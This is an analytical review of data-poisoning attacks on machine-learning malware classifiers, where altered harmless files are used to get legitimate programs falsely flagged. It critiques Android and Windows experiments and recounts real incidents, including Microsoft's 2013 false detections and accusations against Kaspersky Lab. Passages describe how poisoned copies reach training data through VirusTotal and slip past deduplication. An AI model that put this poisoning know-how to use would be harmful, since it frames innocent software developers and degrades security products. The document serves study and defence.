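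Lan and colleagues describe the attack more dramatically. In their abstract, they claim denial of service with as little as 1% poison, and in their introduction they put the resulting loss of performance at 15%, which matches none of their detailed results. The neural network's results come closest to supporting these claims. With its false positive rate fixed at 0.1%, its detection rate fell from 54.9% to 43.3% at 1% poison. For the boosted trees, it fell from 85.2% to 83.9%, which is less than the usual variation between random splits.

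The dictionary attack on SpamBayes did far more harm at the same ratio because each attack message contained so many words, whereas a mislabelled app has only its own features. Lan and colleagues also chose the apps at random, and a more careful choice might do more harm.

The simulation could also be more favourable to the attacker than reality, because the false labels seem to replace the correct ones on apps already in the training set. A real attacker would upload altered copies, and the correctly labelled originals, which have the same features, might remain in the training set and counteract them.

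### Framing one app

In the targeted test, Lan and colleagues added between 5 and 1,000 variants of TikTok to the training data, all labelled malicious, and checked whether the classifier then flagged the unaltered app. Each Drebin variant differed from TikTok by a single added feature. For the other two feature sets, each variant had one value raised by 0.1. Without these variants in the training data, none of the classifiers flagged TikTok in any of the ten runs.

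Five variants, or 0.015% of the training set, were enough to get TikTok flagged in most runs when the decision threshold allowed a false positive rate of 1%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the results depended heavily on the classifier. Each attack success rate below is the percentage of ten runs in which the attack succeeded.

| Features and model | 5 variants, 1% false positive rate | 5 variants, 0.1% | 100 variants, 0.1% | 1,000 variants, 0.1% |
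|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear model | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 100% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Drebin, neural network | 80% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 100% | 90% | 100% | not tested |
| MalScan, random forest | 100% | 80% | 100% | not tested |

At the stricter setting, the linear model and the boosted trees both resisted five variants, and the linear model resisted even 1,000. The attack's success rate against the boosted trees rose gradually, from 30% at ten variants to 100% at 500. The neural network's results varied with no clear relation to the number of variants, though much of that could be chance with only ten runs each. The random forests were easy to fool at both settings.

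The 0.1% setting is more relevant to commercial products, whose developers typically aim for a rate about that low. At that setting, five variants can frame an app for three of the five classifiers, compared with all five at the looser setting, which would be too loose for many products.

### Why the threshold matters so much

Each test set contained roughly 4,000 harmless apps, so a false positive rate of 1% means that about 40 of them score above the threshold, and a rate of 0.1% means that about four do. For TikTok to be flagged at the 1% rate, the poisoned data has to raise TikTok's score above those of all but about 40 harmless apps. At the 0.1% rate, TikTok has to outscore all but about four, and those four may be unusual apps with very high scores.

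The two thresholds can be far apart. At the 1% threshold, the unpoisoned linear model caught 92.5% of malware. At the 0.1% threshold it caught only 57%, so a harmless app would have to score as more malicious than the other 43% of malware to be flagged.

This may also explain why 1,000 variants had no more effect than five. The linear model in the study is a support vector machine, which largely stops adjusting its weights for a training example once the example is on the correct side by a set margin. All the variants could be past that margin and still be well below the strict threshold, in which case adding more would change the model little. Lan and colleagues did not test this. Their own explanation concerns the boosted trees, which they think are flexible enough to learn to misclassify TikTok while still classifying apps in general correctly.

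A strict threshold therefore gives some protection, but it leaves most of these classifiers missing a lot of malware. At 0.1%, the linear model, the neural network and the two random forests all missed between a third and a half of the malware even without poisoned training data. The boosted trees missed only 12%, but they were the ones that a few hundred variants defeated almost every time.

The strict results are also less certain because only about four apps determine the threshold, so a different random split can change it considerably. The neural network's detection rate at 0.1% varied by around 15 percentage points between splits, compared with about one point at the looser setting.

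A developer would have had trouble noticing the attack from the usual performance figures. At a false positive rate of 1%, the Drebin models' detection rates stayed within about one percentage point of their values without poisoning. Lan and colleagues tried a defence that checks training labels against those of similar examples, but it mostly failed to protect TikTok at that false positive rate.

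Lan and colleagues' figures do not show whether the poisoning affected other harmless apps. They reset the threshold for each poisoned classifier to give a false positive rate of 1% or 0.1%, so the total number of false alarms could not rise. Apps similar to TikTok might have replaced other apps among those flagged, and the results would look the same.

### How far the results carry over

The targeted test's biggest weakness is that it has only one target. Harmless apps differ greatly in how likely a classifier is to flag them even before it is poisoned. In *From Signals to Behaviors*, Song, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a Drebin classifier on 30,000 apps with no deliberate poisoning. It flagged 3.3% of 300 recent harmless apps, but 65.2% of 270 harmless apps that each requested at least nine sensitive permissions. If an app already scores close to the threshold, a little poison is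 enough to get it flagged.

Lan and colleagues do not report TikTok's starting score, how many similar harmless apps the training set contained, or whether it included a correctly labelled copy of TikTok. All three would affect how many variants the attack needs. The mapping app could be an easier target than TikTok, because it asks for the user's location and, as a small developer's product, may have few similar apps in the dataset. It could also be harder, if the dataset has many other navigation apps. Results from one target are not enough to tell which is true. Yang and colleagues used 30 harmless targets, but their experiments are on Windows programs.

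Lan and colleagues edited the lists of numbers that represent TikTok and assigned the labels themselves, without building the variants as working apps. This is fairly realistic for Drebin, since an extra function call can add a single feature, although a working variant might change several at once. It is less realistic for MaMaDroid, whose features are probabilities. The probabilities of everything that can follow a given call must add up to 1, so raising one by 0.1 without lowering the others gives numbers that no real app would produce. The high success rate against MaMaDroid therefore needs to be confirmed with real app files.

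The experiment also differs from practice in using equal numbers of harmless and malicious apps. *TESSERACT* (2024), a study of bias in malware experiments, cites estimates that 6% to about 16% of Android apps are malicious, and uses 10% in its own tests. With that mix and the rates in the first table, 53% of the apps flagged by the linear model trained on 20% poison would be harmless, compared with 11% in Lan and colleagues' balanced test set.

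Training on a more realistic mix could make the attack weaker or stronger. More correctly labelled harmless apps would counteract the poison, but with fewer genuine malicious examples, the same number of mislabelled apps would make up a larger share of the examples labelled as malware. A poisoning ratio of 1% adds about one false example for every 50 genuine malicious ones in a balanced training set, and about one for every ten if only 10% of the set is malware.

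Results from a single Android dataset are risky to generalise. Chow and colleagues ran five classifiers on two datasets that cover the same years and follow current guidelines, and all five scored consistently higher on one of them. The malicious apps in Lan and colleagues' data are also spread unusually evenly, with 100 to 114 from each of 196 families. In Joyce and colleagues' data, 12 families account for about a third of the malicious files.

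Lan and colleagues split their apps at random, so the training and test apps come from the same eight months, whereas a classifier in use has to judge apps newer than its training data. On a measure that combines detections with false alarms, Song and colleagues' Drebin classifier scored 97.8% on apps from the same years as its training data and 82.6% on newer ones. Poisoning might do more or less damage to a classifier that is already out of date, and Lan and colleagues' design cannot show which.

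In *The Impact of Active Learning on Availability Data Poisoning for Android Malware Classifiers*, McFadden, Kan and colleagues studied how continued retraining affects a classifier hit by an untargeted poisoning attack. They used active learning, in which the classifier's owner obtains correct labels for selected new apps and retrains on them. According to *RPAL*, their poster on the work, the dataset had 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, in date order, of which 10% were malware. They report an average recovery rate of 70% and an average time to recovery of about nine months. That is encouraging for untargeted poisoning, but correct labels for other apps may do little for a single app that an attacker has targeted, and nine months of false alarms could ruin a small developer.

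All of Lan and colleagues' training results also assume that the altered apps get into the training set. They could plausibly get in through VirusTotal. Joyce and colleagues drew their dataset from new submissions to VirusTotal, and its training part includes 208,000 Android apps. But they picked files at random from those available each week, including up to 2,000 malicious Android apps, so an uploaded variant might not be chosen. They also discarded any file nearly identical to one already selected from the same week, so five close copies of TikTok submitted together would probably count as one.

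Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of AndroVenom. Replication matters most for the 0.015% figure, because it comes from simulated variants of a single app, and least for the labelling result, because that experiment used real engines and a large control group.

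## Experiments on Windows programs

Yang and colleagues come closest to repeating the targeted Android experiment. They worked with Windows programs, chose 30 harmless targets instead of one, and trained classifiers on real altered files with labels from real antivirus engines. Their attack, Bi-Iocane, both disguises malware as harmless software and makes harmless software look malicious. They call the second part defamation, and it is a form of label spoofing. Only defamation threatens a harmless program such as a desktop version of the mapping app, but some of the study's headline figures combine the two parts.

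### Small patterns and whole files

With Bi-Iocane, Yang and colleagues exploit the mismatch described earlier, in which adding a short pattern to a harmless program can reverse an engine's verdict while barely changing the features that a classifier uses. Unlike AndroVenom, Bi-Iocane does not need a gap in the features.

Some classifiers use counts of how often each byte value occurs in a file, and a short insertion changes only a few of those counts. Others read the file's raw bytes through a neural network, where the pattern is a tiny part of a very long input. Both kinds receive the pattern, so the attack works only if the pattern is so faint that training links the "malicious" label to the rest of the file instead.

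In *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2016) reconstructed signatures from four commercial antivirus products and found that simple byte patterns could approximate 38% of them on average. Several of those patterns had little to do with what the malware did. They also showed that an attacker could plant such patterns in harmless data and get a virus scanner to delete a user's emails. But the engines on VirusTotal also use heuristics and machine learning, as Joyce and colleagues note, so a short pattern will not trigger all of them.

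The evidence that alteration barely changes a file's features is weaker for harmless programs than for malware. Yang and colleagues plot the features of 30 files before and after alteration, and the two groups overlap substantially, but all 30 are malware disguised as harmless software. Disguising malware changed about 0.0009% of a file for each engine, while making a harmless program look malicious changed 0.13%, more than a hundred times as much. That is still only about 1,300 bytes in a one-megabyte file, the largest size in the study. We have to judge from the training results whether this change is small enough.

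### How often engines supplied the false label

Yang and colleagues installed 13 antivirus engines on their own machines and found effective patterns for ten of them. Those ten flagged harmless programs with added patterns 85.96% of the time on average. The rate was close to 100% for four engines, including Microsoft Defender, and about 54% for the two most resistant, which may depend more on context or on combinations of patterns.

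The average leaves out the three engines for which the researchers found no effective pattern. Counting them as zero lowers it to 66%. The higher figure is more relevant if the attacker can choose which engines to target, and the 66% figure is more relevant if a dataset builder relies on an engine the attacker did not choose.

The researchers also submitted 30 of the altered programs and their originals to VirusTotal. The average number of detections rose from 0 for the originals to 25.90 for the altered versions, about twice the 13 that Lan and colleagues measured for altered Android apps. VirusTotal uses roughly 70 engines, so this average exceeds every cut-off described earlier, including the one at 30% of the engines. Yang and colleagues give only the average, so some of the 30 altered programs may have received far fewer detections.

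Even if all 13 locally tested engines flagged every file, about half of the detections must have come from other engines. One possible reason is that some engines share a licence or an owner, so a pattern that triggers one also triggers the others. In that case, fewer than 26 engines would count under the labelling rule of Joyce and colleagues, which requires five engines without known ties. An older study by Wressnegger and colleagues is evidence against this explanation. It found that only 8% of the simple signatures matched patterns that more than one product detected, although it covered far fewer products.

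The alteration itself may also have looked suspicious. Changing a digitally signed Windows program, for instance, invalidates its signature. Yang and colleagues compared the altered programs only with untouched originals, not with rebuilt copies as Lan and colleagues did, so their test cannot separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of tampering. Either way, a dataset builder ends up with a falsely labeled file.

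### From false labels to false alarms

For the training experiments, Yang and colleagues collected 241,070 Windows files, half of them malicious, and used 70% for training and 20% for testing. The harmless files were widely used commercial applications and parts of Windows. The team trained eight classifiers. Two read raw bytes, two treat the file as an image, and others use summary statistics, the file's structure or its sequence of instructions.

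For each target, the researchers made an altered version and near-copies with small random differences. They added these to the training data with the labels the engines supplied, retrained every classifier from scratch, and checked how it classified the original program. Before the poisoning, all the classifiers had labeled every target correctly.

They ran the experiment with two sets of labels, one from Microsoft Defender alone and one from all 13 engines, where a file counted as malicious if at least one engine flagged it. The table gives the attack success rate for the 30 harmless targets, averaged over the eight classifiers.

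| Poisoned copies per target | Share of training set per target | Success with Defender labels | Success with labels from 13 engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 74.58% | 58.33% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 80.83% | 71.25% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 88.75% | 80.42% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 95.83% | 81.25% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 97.47% | 87.50% |

Eight classifiers each judged 30 targets, giving 240 verdicts. With labels from 13 engines, five copies per target made 140 of those verdicts wrong, and 100 copies made 210 wrong (87.50%). The 92.08% success rate in the study's abstract is the average of that 87.50% and the 96.66% for 30 malware targets that the attack disguised as harmless.

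The attack did worse with 13 engines than with one. Yang and colleagues think this is because the files carried patterns for several engines at once and so differed more from the originals. Their measurements fit that explanation. The patterns for Defender changed 0.02% of a file on average, while the averages for all ten engines add up to about 1.3%. As in the earlier worked example, copies that are too different from the target lose their influence on its score. The false label itself was no harder to get, because detection by any single engine was enough, and dataset builders normally use stricter cut-offs. An attacker who has to meet one of those may need to add more patterns, which makes each copy less useful.

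The percentages per target understate the total poisoning, because the classifiers trained on copies of 60 targets at once, 30 harmless and 30 malicious. At the highest dose, the copies together made up 3.7% of the training set. Copies of one harmless program might have helped cause a similar harmless program to be flagged as malicious.

A smaller test with one target at a time avoids this problem. The harmless target was the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus product. With five copies, five of the eight classifiers flagged it when the labels came from Defender, and six did when the labels came from 13 engines. With 100 copies, all eight flagged it in both cases. This is only one program, but it shows that the attack can work without copies of other targets.

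Differences of a few percentage points in these results probably mean little. With labels from 13 engines, the success rate against one of the raw-byte classifiers was 97% at 25 copies, 70% at 50 and 87% at 100. Doubling the number of copies should not weaken an attack so much, so chance in training probably has a large effect. Those three figures cover all 60 targets. For the 30 harmless targets, Yang and colleagues give only the average over all eight classifiers, so it is unclear which kinds of classifier are most likely to flag them as malicious.

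### The missing threshold

The Android results depended heavily on the decision threshold, and Yang and colleagues do not report the false positive rates at which their classifiers operated. They report F1, a measure that combines precision (P, the share of flags that are correct) with the detection rate (D):

F1 = 2PD / (P + D)

Without poisoning, the eight classifiers had an average F1 of 97.43%. Half of the test set was malicious, so if the errors were split evenly between the two classes, the classifiers wrongly flagged about 2.6% of harmless programs. That is far above the 0.1% that developers often aim for, and the success rates on Windows could fall at a stricter threshold, as they did for some of the Android classifiers. This is probably the main reason not to apply the Windows success rates directly to commercial products.

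The changes in F1 would give a developer no reason to suspect poisoning. The average fell by at most 0.15 percentage points, in a run that disguised a piece of malware, and by 0.08 or 0.09 points in the runs that targeted only the Kaspersky program. Individual classifiers changed more, from 0.54 points below their unpoisoned score to 0.62 above it. Six existing defences that the researchers tried left most of the attack's effect in place.

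Other harmless programs may also have been wrongly flagged, even though F1 stayed steady. The test set had about 48,000 files, so a fall of 0.08 points amounts to roughly 40 more wrong verdicts. Some of those could be false alarms on programs that resemble the target, such as other products built from the same components, which the published averages would not reveal.

### Altered programs used as general poison

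In an earlier Windows study, *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Kozák and Jureček (2025) altered harmless programs to mislead classifiers directly, without involving antivirus engines. They reversed the goal of existing software for disguising malware, so that it kept changing a harmless program until a classifier classified it as malicious.

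The first experiments altered programs to fool classifiers that were already trained, in eight combinations of software and classifier. The classifiers flagged between 16% and 98% of the altered harmless programs, depending on the combination, and at least 84% in three of them. Harmless programs were easier to disguise than malware in those three combinations, and malware was easier in the other five. These are evasion attacks, so they don't change the verdict on the unaltered program.

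Kozák and Jureček then used the altered files as training data for a classifier made of boosted decision trees. The training set had 30,000 files, half of them malicious, and the test set had 200,000. At 10% contamination and a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier detected 83.88% of malware when the poison was altered harmless programs, and 86.07% when it was altered malware. With a mixture of the two it detected 86.43%. (Full contamination meant 15,000 altered files, so 10% presumably means 1,500, or 5% of the whole training set.)

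The experiment had no target, so this result shows general damage to the classifier rather than a false flag on a chosen program. The comparison also fixes the false positive rate at 1%, so any harm appears as missed malware instead of extra false alarms. Kozák and Jureček describe the attack as indiscriminate and leave targeted poisoning with altered harmless files to future work.

The altered files also seem to have kept their true labels, since they replaced genuine files of the same class. Training on harmless programs that look malicious but are labelled harmless should make a classifier less likely to treat malicious-looking features as signs of malware. It would then miss more malware, which fits the result, but it would also be less likely to flag the mapping program.

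Part of the gap between 83.88% and 86.07% may be unrelated to the alterations. All the harmless programs came from a single clean installation of Windows 10. Replacing files from a large public dataset with altered versions of these programs made the harmless half of the training set less varied, which could lower detection by itself. A control with the same programs unaltered would have helped to settle this, but the paper does not report one.

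The damage was also small and inconsistent in a test that used one kind of alteration at a time and at most 2,000 training files. The classifier detected 62.44% of malware before poisoning, and between 59.58% and 63.70% with altered harmless programs in the training data. Detection rose slightly in three of the eight cases.

Two later experiments suggest that false labels matter more than altered files. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reports that adding altered malware labelled as harmless, equal to 0.5% of the training data, raised the share of altered malware that a classifier missed from 26.1% to 92.8%. When the same kind of file was correctly labelled, the classifier generally became better at catching altered malware. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) likewise reports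 that altered malware harmed performance when mislabelled but left it stable when correctly labelled. Both studies measure missed malware, so they are only indirect evidence about false alarms.

### Whether poisoned files would reach a real training set

The Android and Windows experiments test different parts of the route from an altered file to a false alarm.

| | Lan and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Kozák and Jureček |
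|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Android | Windows | Windows |
| Poison in the training data | Edited lists of features for the targeted test | Altered program files | Altered program files |
| Labels on the poison | False, assigned by the researchers | False, supplied by antivirus engines | Apparently true |
| Harmless targets | One | 30 together, and one alone | None |
| Classifiers trained on poisoned data | Five | Eight | One |
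| False positive rates in the results | 0.1% and 1% | Not reported | 1% to 5% |

Yang and colleagues tested the most stages of the attack. Real engines gave their altered files false labels, and those files then changed classifiers' verdicts on untouched programs. But in all three studies the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves, and none tested whether such files would pass the checks that a security company applies to incoming data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that checks on where files come from, removal of duplicates, later rescans and manual review could interfere with the attack.

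Removing duplicates could greatly weaken the attack, which depends on having several near-copies of one program. But Joyce and colleagues check for duplicates only among files from the same week, and their training data cover 52 weeks. An attacker could upload one copy a week and hope that the random selection picked up a few. Five copies were often enough in the Windows experiment, but the training set that Joyce and colleagues built is about 15 times as large and might also contain more correctly labelled programs similar to the target.

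Rescanning the files later would help only if the engines had withdrawn their detections by then. Yang and colleagues do not report whether the detections on VirusTotal lasted. An engine might keep flagging the files for months, because the added pattern matches one of its signatures.

Security companies also have information that the builders of public datasets lack. According to Joyce and colleagues, large companies use their own infrastructure and data from customers' machines to collect malware that is actively spreading, and they exchange files with one another. A company could be suspicious of a file that had appeared on VirusTotal but never on a customer's computer. None of these experiments makes clear how much weight companies give to such evidence.

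The closest thing to a test of such checks is a simulation by Dolejš and colleagues, who studied malware mislabelled as harmless. They screened files with three classifiers, each examining a different kind of feature, and admitted a file to the training set only if all three agreed on it. This filter stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered malware and kept 84.5% of the clean files. However, when mislabelled files did enter the training set, the heavily altered ones lowered the main classifier's detection rate only from 94.7% to 93.1%, while more lightly altered ones lowered it to 86.0%. The researchers describe the lightly altered files as highly detectable too, but the 95.6% figure does not include them.

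A similar filter might work well against defamation. If an altered copy of the mapping program keeps almost the same features, the three classifiers should all classify it as harmless, contradicting the engines' label, and the company could hold the file back for a closer look. But the filter would also hold back real malware that the engines detect and the classifiers miss, and a new classifier especially needs to learn from those files. Dolejš and colleagues did not try the filter on harmless programs labelled malicious, so it is not known how much it would help or harm in that case.

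## Recorded attacks on antivirus companies' data

Antivirus companies have recorded outsiders, not researchers, getting corrupted files into working systems. Between about 2009 and 2013, still-unidentified people sent altered harmless files to several companies, and products from Microsoft and Kaspersky Lab then flagged unaltered legitimate programs as malicious. Where the companies gave enough detail to tell, the files corrupted malware signatures or a collection of known malware. No company appears to have described this happening to a trained classifier.

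### Microsoft's wrong detections of March 2013

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus products started to flag an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson service and a small file utility. They gave each the name of a malware family. Customers saw the Epson service, for example, identified as FakeRean, a kind of fake security software. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) puts the number of affected customers in the hundreds of thousands. Microsoft, where Jia and Batchelder worked, corrected the detections within eight hours and then looked for the cause.

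The cause was a batch of hundreds of crafted clean files that someone had sent in the day before. Crafted clean files are harmless files altered to trick antivirus systems into treating them as malware. These ones contained fragments of the patterns that Microsoft and other companies used to recognise malware. The slides for the talk *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) give a total of about 300 such files between 6 March and 12 April, so most of them probably came on the first day.

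The slides indicate that the attacker submitted the files anonymously to VirusTotal. Many of the antivirus companies that received them wrote signatures for them and passed the files on to others. A company that received one of these files later would have seen that several others had already flagged it as malicious, although they were all reacting to the same planted fragments.

Microsoft's system collected files from such sources and analysed them automatically, taking other companies' verdicts into account. It misclassified the crafted files as obfuscated malware, which is disguised to make analysis harder, and generated signatures for them. At least one signature was of a type that Microsoft called proactive, which is meant to catch related files too. The signature generator used a clean part of the crafted file as its pattern, and the original program contained the same part. When Microsoft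 sent the signature to customers, it therefore matched the unaltered program on their computers. At least one partner company copied a signature from Microsoft and also flagged clean software.

This is essentially the allergy attack that Chung and Mok demonstrated on worm signatures seven years earlier. The attacker's method also amounted to label spoofing, although the published accounts do not mention a trained classifier like those that Lan and colleagues later misled in simulation.

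The three wrong detections reached customers despite Microsoft's safeguards against ordinary false positives. Batchelder and Jia list these safeguards as a validation process for new signatures, large collections of clean files and live monitoring. Microsoft's system also acted on the crafted files within a day, even though they had appeared only in the channels companies use to exchange samples.

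The attacker may not have wanted to harm Brother or Epson. Batchelder and Jia assumed that the first wave was meant to find weaknesses in Microsoft's automation, which would make the printer owners accidental victims. They described an attack on a chosen program as a future danger. They searched the previous three months for signs that someone had rehearsed one and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. The incident shows that corrupted data can get an unmodified program flagged, but not that anyone has used such data to frame a particular developer.

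### Junk files and a repeat in December

A second wave began on 29 April 2013 and was still going on when Batchelder and Jia gave their talk in October. It consisted of about 2,000 junk files, built to look like programs and to set off other companies' engines. Batchelder and Jia thought the attacker was now looking for weak signatures. Some of Microsoft's signatures relied on a short file fingerprint that two different files could share, so a signature for a junk file could also match a legitimate program. One junk file shared a fingerprint with VisualBoyAdvance, a program for playing Game Boy games on a computer. In their slides, Batchelder and Jia call the result "almost" a false positive, so it seems no customer was affected.

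Two crafted files also appeared in the August 2013 test set of AV-Test, a German laboratory that rates antivirus products. According to Andreas Marx of AV-Test, who traced their route, antivirus companies pass files to services that pool them and supply them to other companies and testers. Testers select their files but ultimately trust the companies that supplied them. Two files would hardly change a product's score. The incentive is a larger problem, because a product that wrongly flags such a file gets credit, while one that correctly leaves it alone appears to have missed malware.

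Microsoft recorded another successful attack in December 2013, two months after the talk. Microsoft's *Protection metrics* (2014), a post signed by Holly Stewart that survives as a copy on the Secure Hunter blog, attributes a rise in wrong detections that month to a single crafted clean file. The share of customers affected reached one in 100,000, compared with about one in a million in a normal month. The post does not name the wrongly flagged program.

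According to Microsoft's *Our protection metrics September results* (2013), these percentages covered about 150 million machines. At the normal rate of one in a million, about 150 of them would have wrong detections in a month. December's rate would mean about 1,500, and in March the total was at least 200,000. Ordinary mistakes could also raise the rate. In September 2013 it was 0.00025%, or roughly 375 machines, mainly because Microsoft's products had flagged an old version of the company's own malware removal tool.

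The December attack came after Microsoft had changed its systems to recognise crafted clean files, so those changes did not stop every attack. The changes may have limited the damage, or the program flagged in December may just have had fewer users than the printer software.

### Steam, QQ and Mail.ru

Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, had a similar problem a few months before Microsoft. In November 2012, its products wrongly flagged the Steam gaming client, the Chinese messaging program QQ and the game centre of the Russian internet company Mail.ru. According to its co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky (2015), in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, the company had for several months repeatedly received copies of these programs through VirusTotal and similar channels. Someone had modified the copies slightly by adding pieces of malicious code. The company's system judged them malicious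 and stored several dozen in its malware database.

The false positives began only when the programs' owners released updates. The system compared each new version with the database, found very similar files and flagged the update. Eugene Kaspersky does not explain why the older versions were not flagged. They may have been on a list of known good files that did not yet include the new versions.

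Of all the recorded incidents, this is the closest to the worked example with the mapping app. A few dozen stored copies were enough, about as many as in the Windows experiments. Kaspersky Lab's system compared files by similarity, as a nearest-neighbour classifier does, but nothing in the account suggests that it used a model with trained weights.

The case also shows that even popular software can be wrongly flagged. Steam had millions of users, and any antivirus company could have obtained a genuine copy for comparison. But every update is a new file, which an engine has to classify before the file has much of a history. Frequent updates therefore increase the risk that a corrupted database will cause a false alarm.

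The evidence for this incident is weaker than for Microsoft's because it comes only from Kaspersky Lab, which described it in detail while defending itself against an accusation. The company declined to give reporters copies of the altered files. Other antivirus companies described similar attacks. Yuval Ben-Itzhak, former chief technology officer of the Czech company AVG, told Reuters that waves of doctored files had arrived, usually four times a year, for about four years. The last wave came in early 2013, and the problem stopped after AVG began filtering such files and improved its detection engine. Staff at Avast, another Czech company, found many altered network drivers, duplicated for different language versions. Neither company told Reuters how many legitimate programs its products had flagged as a result.

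### How one company's verdict spreads to others

The attacks worked partly because antivirus companies relied on one another's verdicts. Several experiments had already shown that false verdicts could spread widely this way. In 2009, a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky Lab to add a false detection for it and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners on VirusTotal flagged the file.

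Kaspersky Lab repeated the experiment with more files and presented it to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. According to *On the way to better testing*, a post on the company's research blog Securelist, its staff made 20 harmless files, added fake detections for ten of them and kept uploading all 20 to VirusTotal. Within ten days, other companies were flagging all ten with fake detections, and as many as 14 companies flagged the same file.

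The other ten files could have served as a control, but Securelist does not report what happened to them. If other engines had flagged those as well, copying could not have been the whole explanation. Securelist concedes that some of the detections probably came from aggressive heuristics, rules that flag a file for looking suspicious. ESET, a Slovak competitor, made a similar objection on its blog, WeLiveSecurity. *Kaspersky, Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) argued that the detections had other causes besides a belief that whatever Kaspersky Lab detects must be malicious.

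Stronger evidence of copying emerged by accident. In March 2010, the Spanish company Panda published a harmless file that let customers check whether their software could reach Panda's servers. Panda's own products flagged it on purpose. According to Panda Security's *Automated false positives*, Kaspersky Lab's engine began to identify the file as Bredolab, an unrelated malware family, on 20 March. Over the next eight weeks, 22 more engines flagged the file. Of those, 14 used some version of the name Bredolab.

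Independent analyses of a harmless file might well produce several false alarms, but they would be very unlikely to name the same wrong family. There were fewer than 14 separate decisions, since some of these engines belonged to the same company or used the same technology. Even so, the shared name is hard to explain without direct or indirect copying. The case also shows that Kaspersky Lab could start such a chain by mistake, only two months after demonstrating one on purpose. The company had removed the signature by early June.

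Dr.Web, Kaspersky Lab's main Russian competitor, ran a different experiment in 2012 or earlier. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, that the company had sent two slightly modified harmless files to a testing laboratory. Dr.Web said openly that the files were clean and did not flag them itself. Seven antivirus products flagged them at once, and about half of all the products did a week later. If Sharov's recollection is right, a small modification was enough to make false detections spread without any company faking a verdict. But the experiment used only two files, and some products may have reacted to the modification itself instead of copying each other's verdicts.

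These experiments used test files that nobody relied on, so they were fairly safe, but they don't show whether a false verdict on a common program would have spread as far. A popular program has more protection than an obscure mapping app, because companies keep lists of known good files and customers complain when it stops working.

Kaspersky Lab and ESET soon jointly blamed the way antivirus products were tested. In *Cascading false positives*, a joint statement on Securelist, Magnus Kalkuhl and David Harley criticised tests in which reviewers scan huge collections of files that nobody has properly checked. These tests penalise a product for not flagging what the others flag, whether or not the file is malicious. They recommended smaller collections of verified files and tests that run the malware. That would reduce the incentive to copy, but a company with too many files to analyse could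 still save work by trusting its competitors.

### The accusation against Kaspersky Lab

In August 2015, Reuters reported that Kaspersky Lab had carried out attacks of this kind. *Ex-Employees Say Antivirus Giant Faked Malware to Damage Rivals* relied on two anonymous former employees who said they belonged to a small group that knew about the operation. They claimed that the company had tried to cause false positives at Microsoft, AVG, Avast and others for more than ten years, most intensively between 2009 and 2013. They said Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish companies he thought were copying his products.

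The method the two sources described matches what Microsoft found. They said staff would study a competitor's detection software for weeks or months, add bad code to a common program and send the result to VirusTotal anonymously. The competitor would classify the altered file as malicious and then flag the original because it looked similar. But Microsoft had presented the technique at an industry conference two years before, so the match does not show that the sources had inside knowledge. The sources declined to describe any specific attack in detail.

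Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations false and said that it had never run a secret campaign to trick competitors. It described the 2010 test as a single experiment that it had made public, using files that could not have disrupted anyone's computer. It also pointed out that it had itself been attacked in 2012, which is relevant but would not rule out its having attacked others.

Two weeks later, Reuters published a second report, which The Moscow Times ran as *Russia's Kaspersky Threatened to 'Rub Out' Rival, E-mail Shows*. It quotes e-mails from 2009 in which Eugene Kaspersky discusses retaliating against AVG. In one he writes of a growing desire "to smack them with their falses", meaning false positives. In another he says that the company will definitely use this method along with others. Kaspersky Lab replied that the e-mails might not be genuine and had come from anonymous sources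 with a hidden agenda.

The e-mails also mention an earlier success in China in 2002 and 2003. A former employee identified the target as Jiangmin, then one of China's largest antivirus companies. According to a Chinese expert who had worked with both companies, Kaspersky Lab faked some of its own detections there, and when Jiangmin copied them, its customers had problems. This technique would have differed from the one in 2013 because it requires no altered files, only a competitor that copies labels without checking them. Panda's list weakly and indirectly supports the claim that Jiangmin copied labels, since Jiangmin was among the engines that adopted the name Bredolab in March 2010, but it doesn't show whether Kaspersky Lab faked detections.

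If the e-mails are genuine, they are good evidence that Eugene Kaspersky wanted to cause false positives at AVG and believed his company had done something similar before. They do not confirm that an attack on AVG followed. AVG reported waves of doctored files from 2009 on, but the timing is also consistent with other attackers. Reuters says it has no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer incident, the best documented of the attacks.

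Other explanations remain open. Ondrej Vlcek, then Avast's chief operating officer, suspected skilled malware writers of attacking the industry for fun. Antivirus companies discussed the attacks at a private meeting in Berlin in October 2013. According to Kaspersky, some participants suspected another antivirus company, while others thought a powerful criminal group might be learning how to get its malware past the main products. Batchelder, whose company had the best evidence, told his staff not to look for the culprit because he cared more about repairing a system built on trust.

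Sharov doubted the accusation, although his company competed with Kaspersky Lab. He argued that a company that analyses every file itself cannot be fooled in this way. That is hard to accept as a general rule, because the crafted files in the Microsoft incident misled Microsoft's own analysis.

### Trained classifiers and later cases

The only recorded incident that explicitly concerns training data for malware classifiers is "VirusTotal Poisoning", which is listed in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The catalogue dates the case to 2020 and credits the report to McAfee's research team, which had noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Somebody had used software to produce many mutated versions of a single ransomware program and uploaded them within a short time. Their code was between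 74% and 98% similar. Many would not run, but several antivirus companies still classified them as members of the family.

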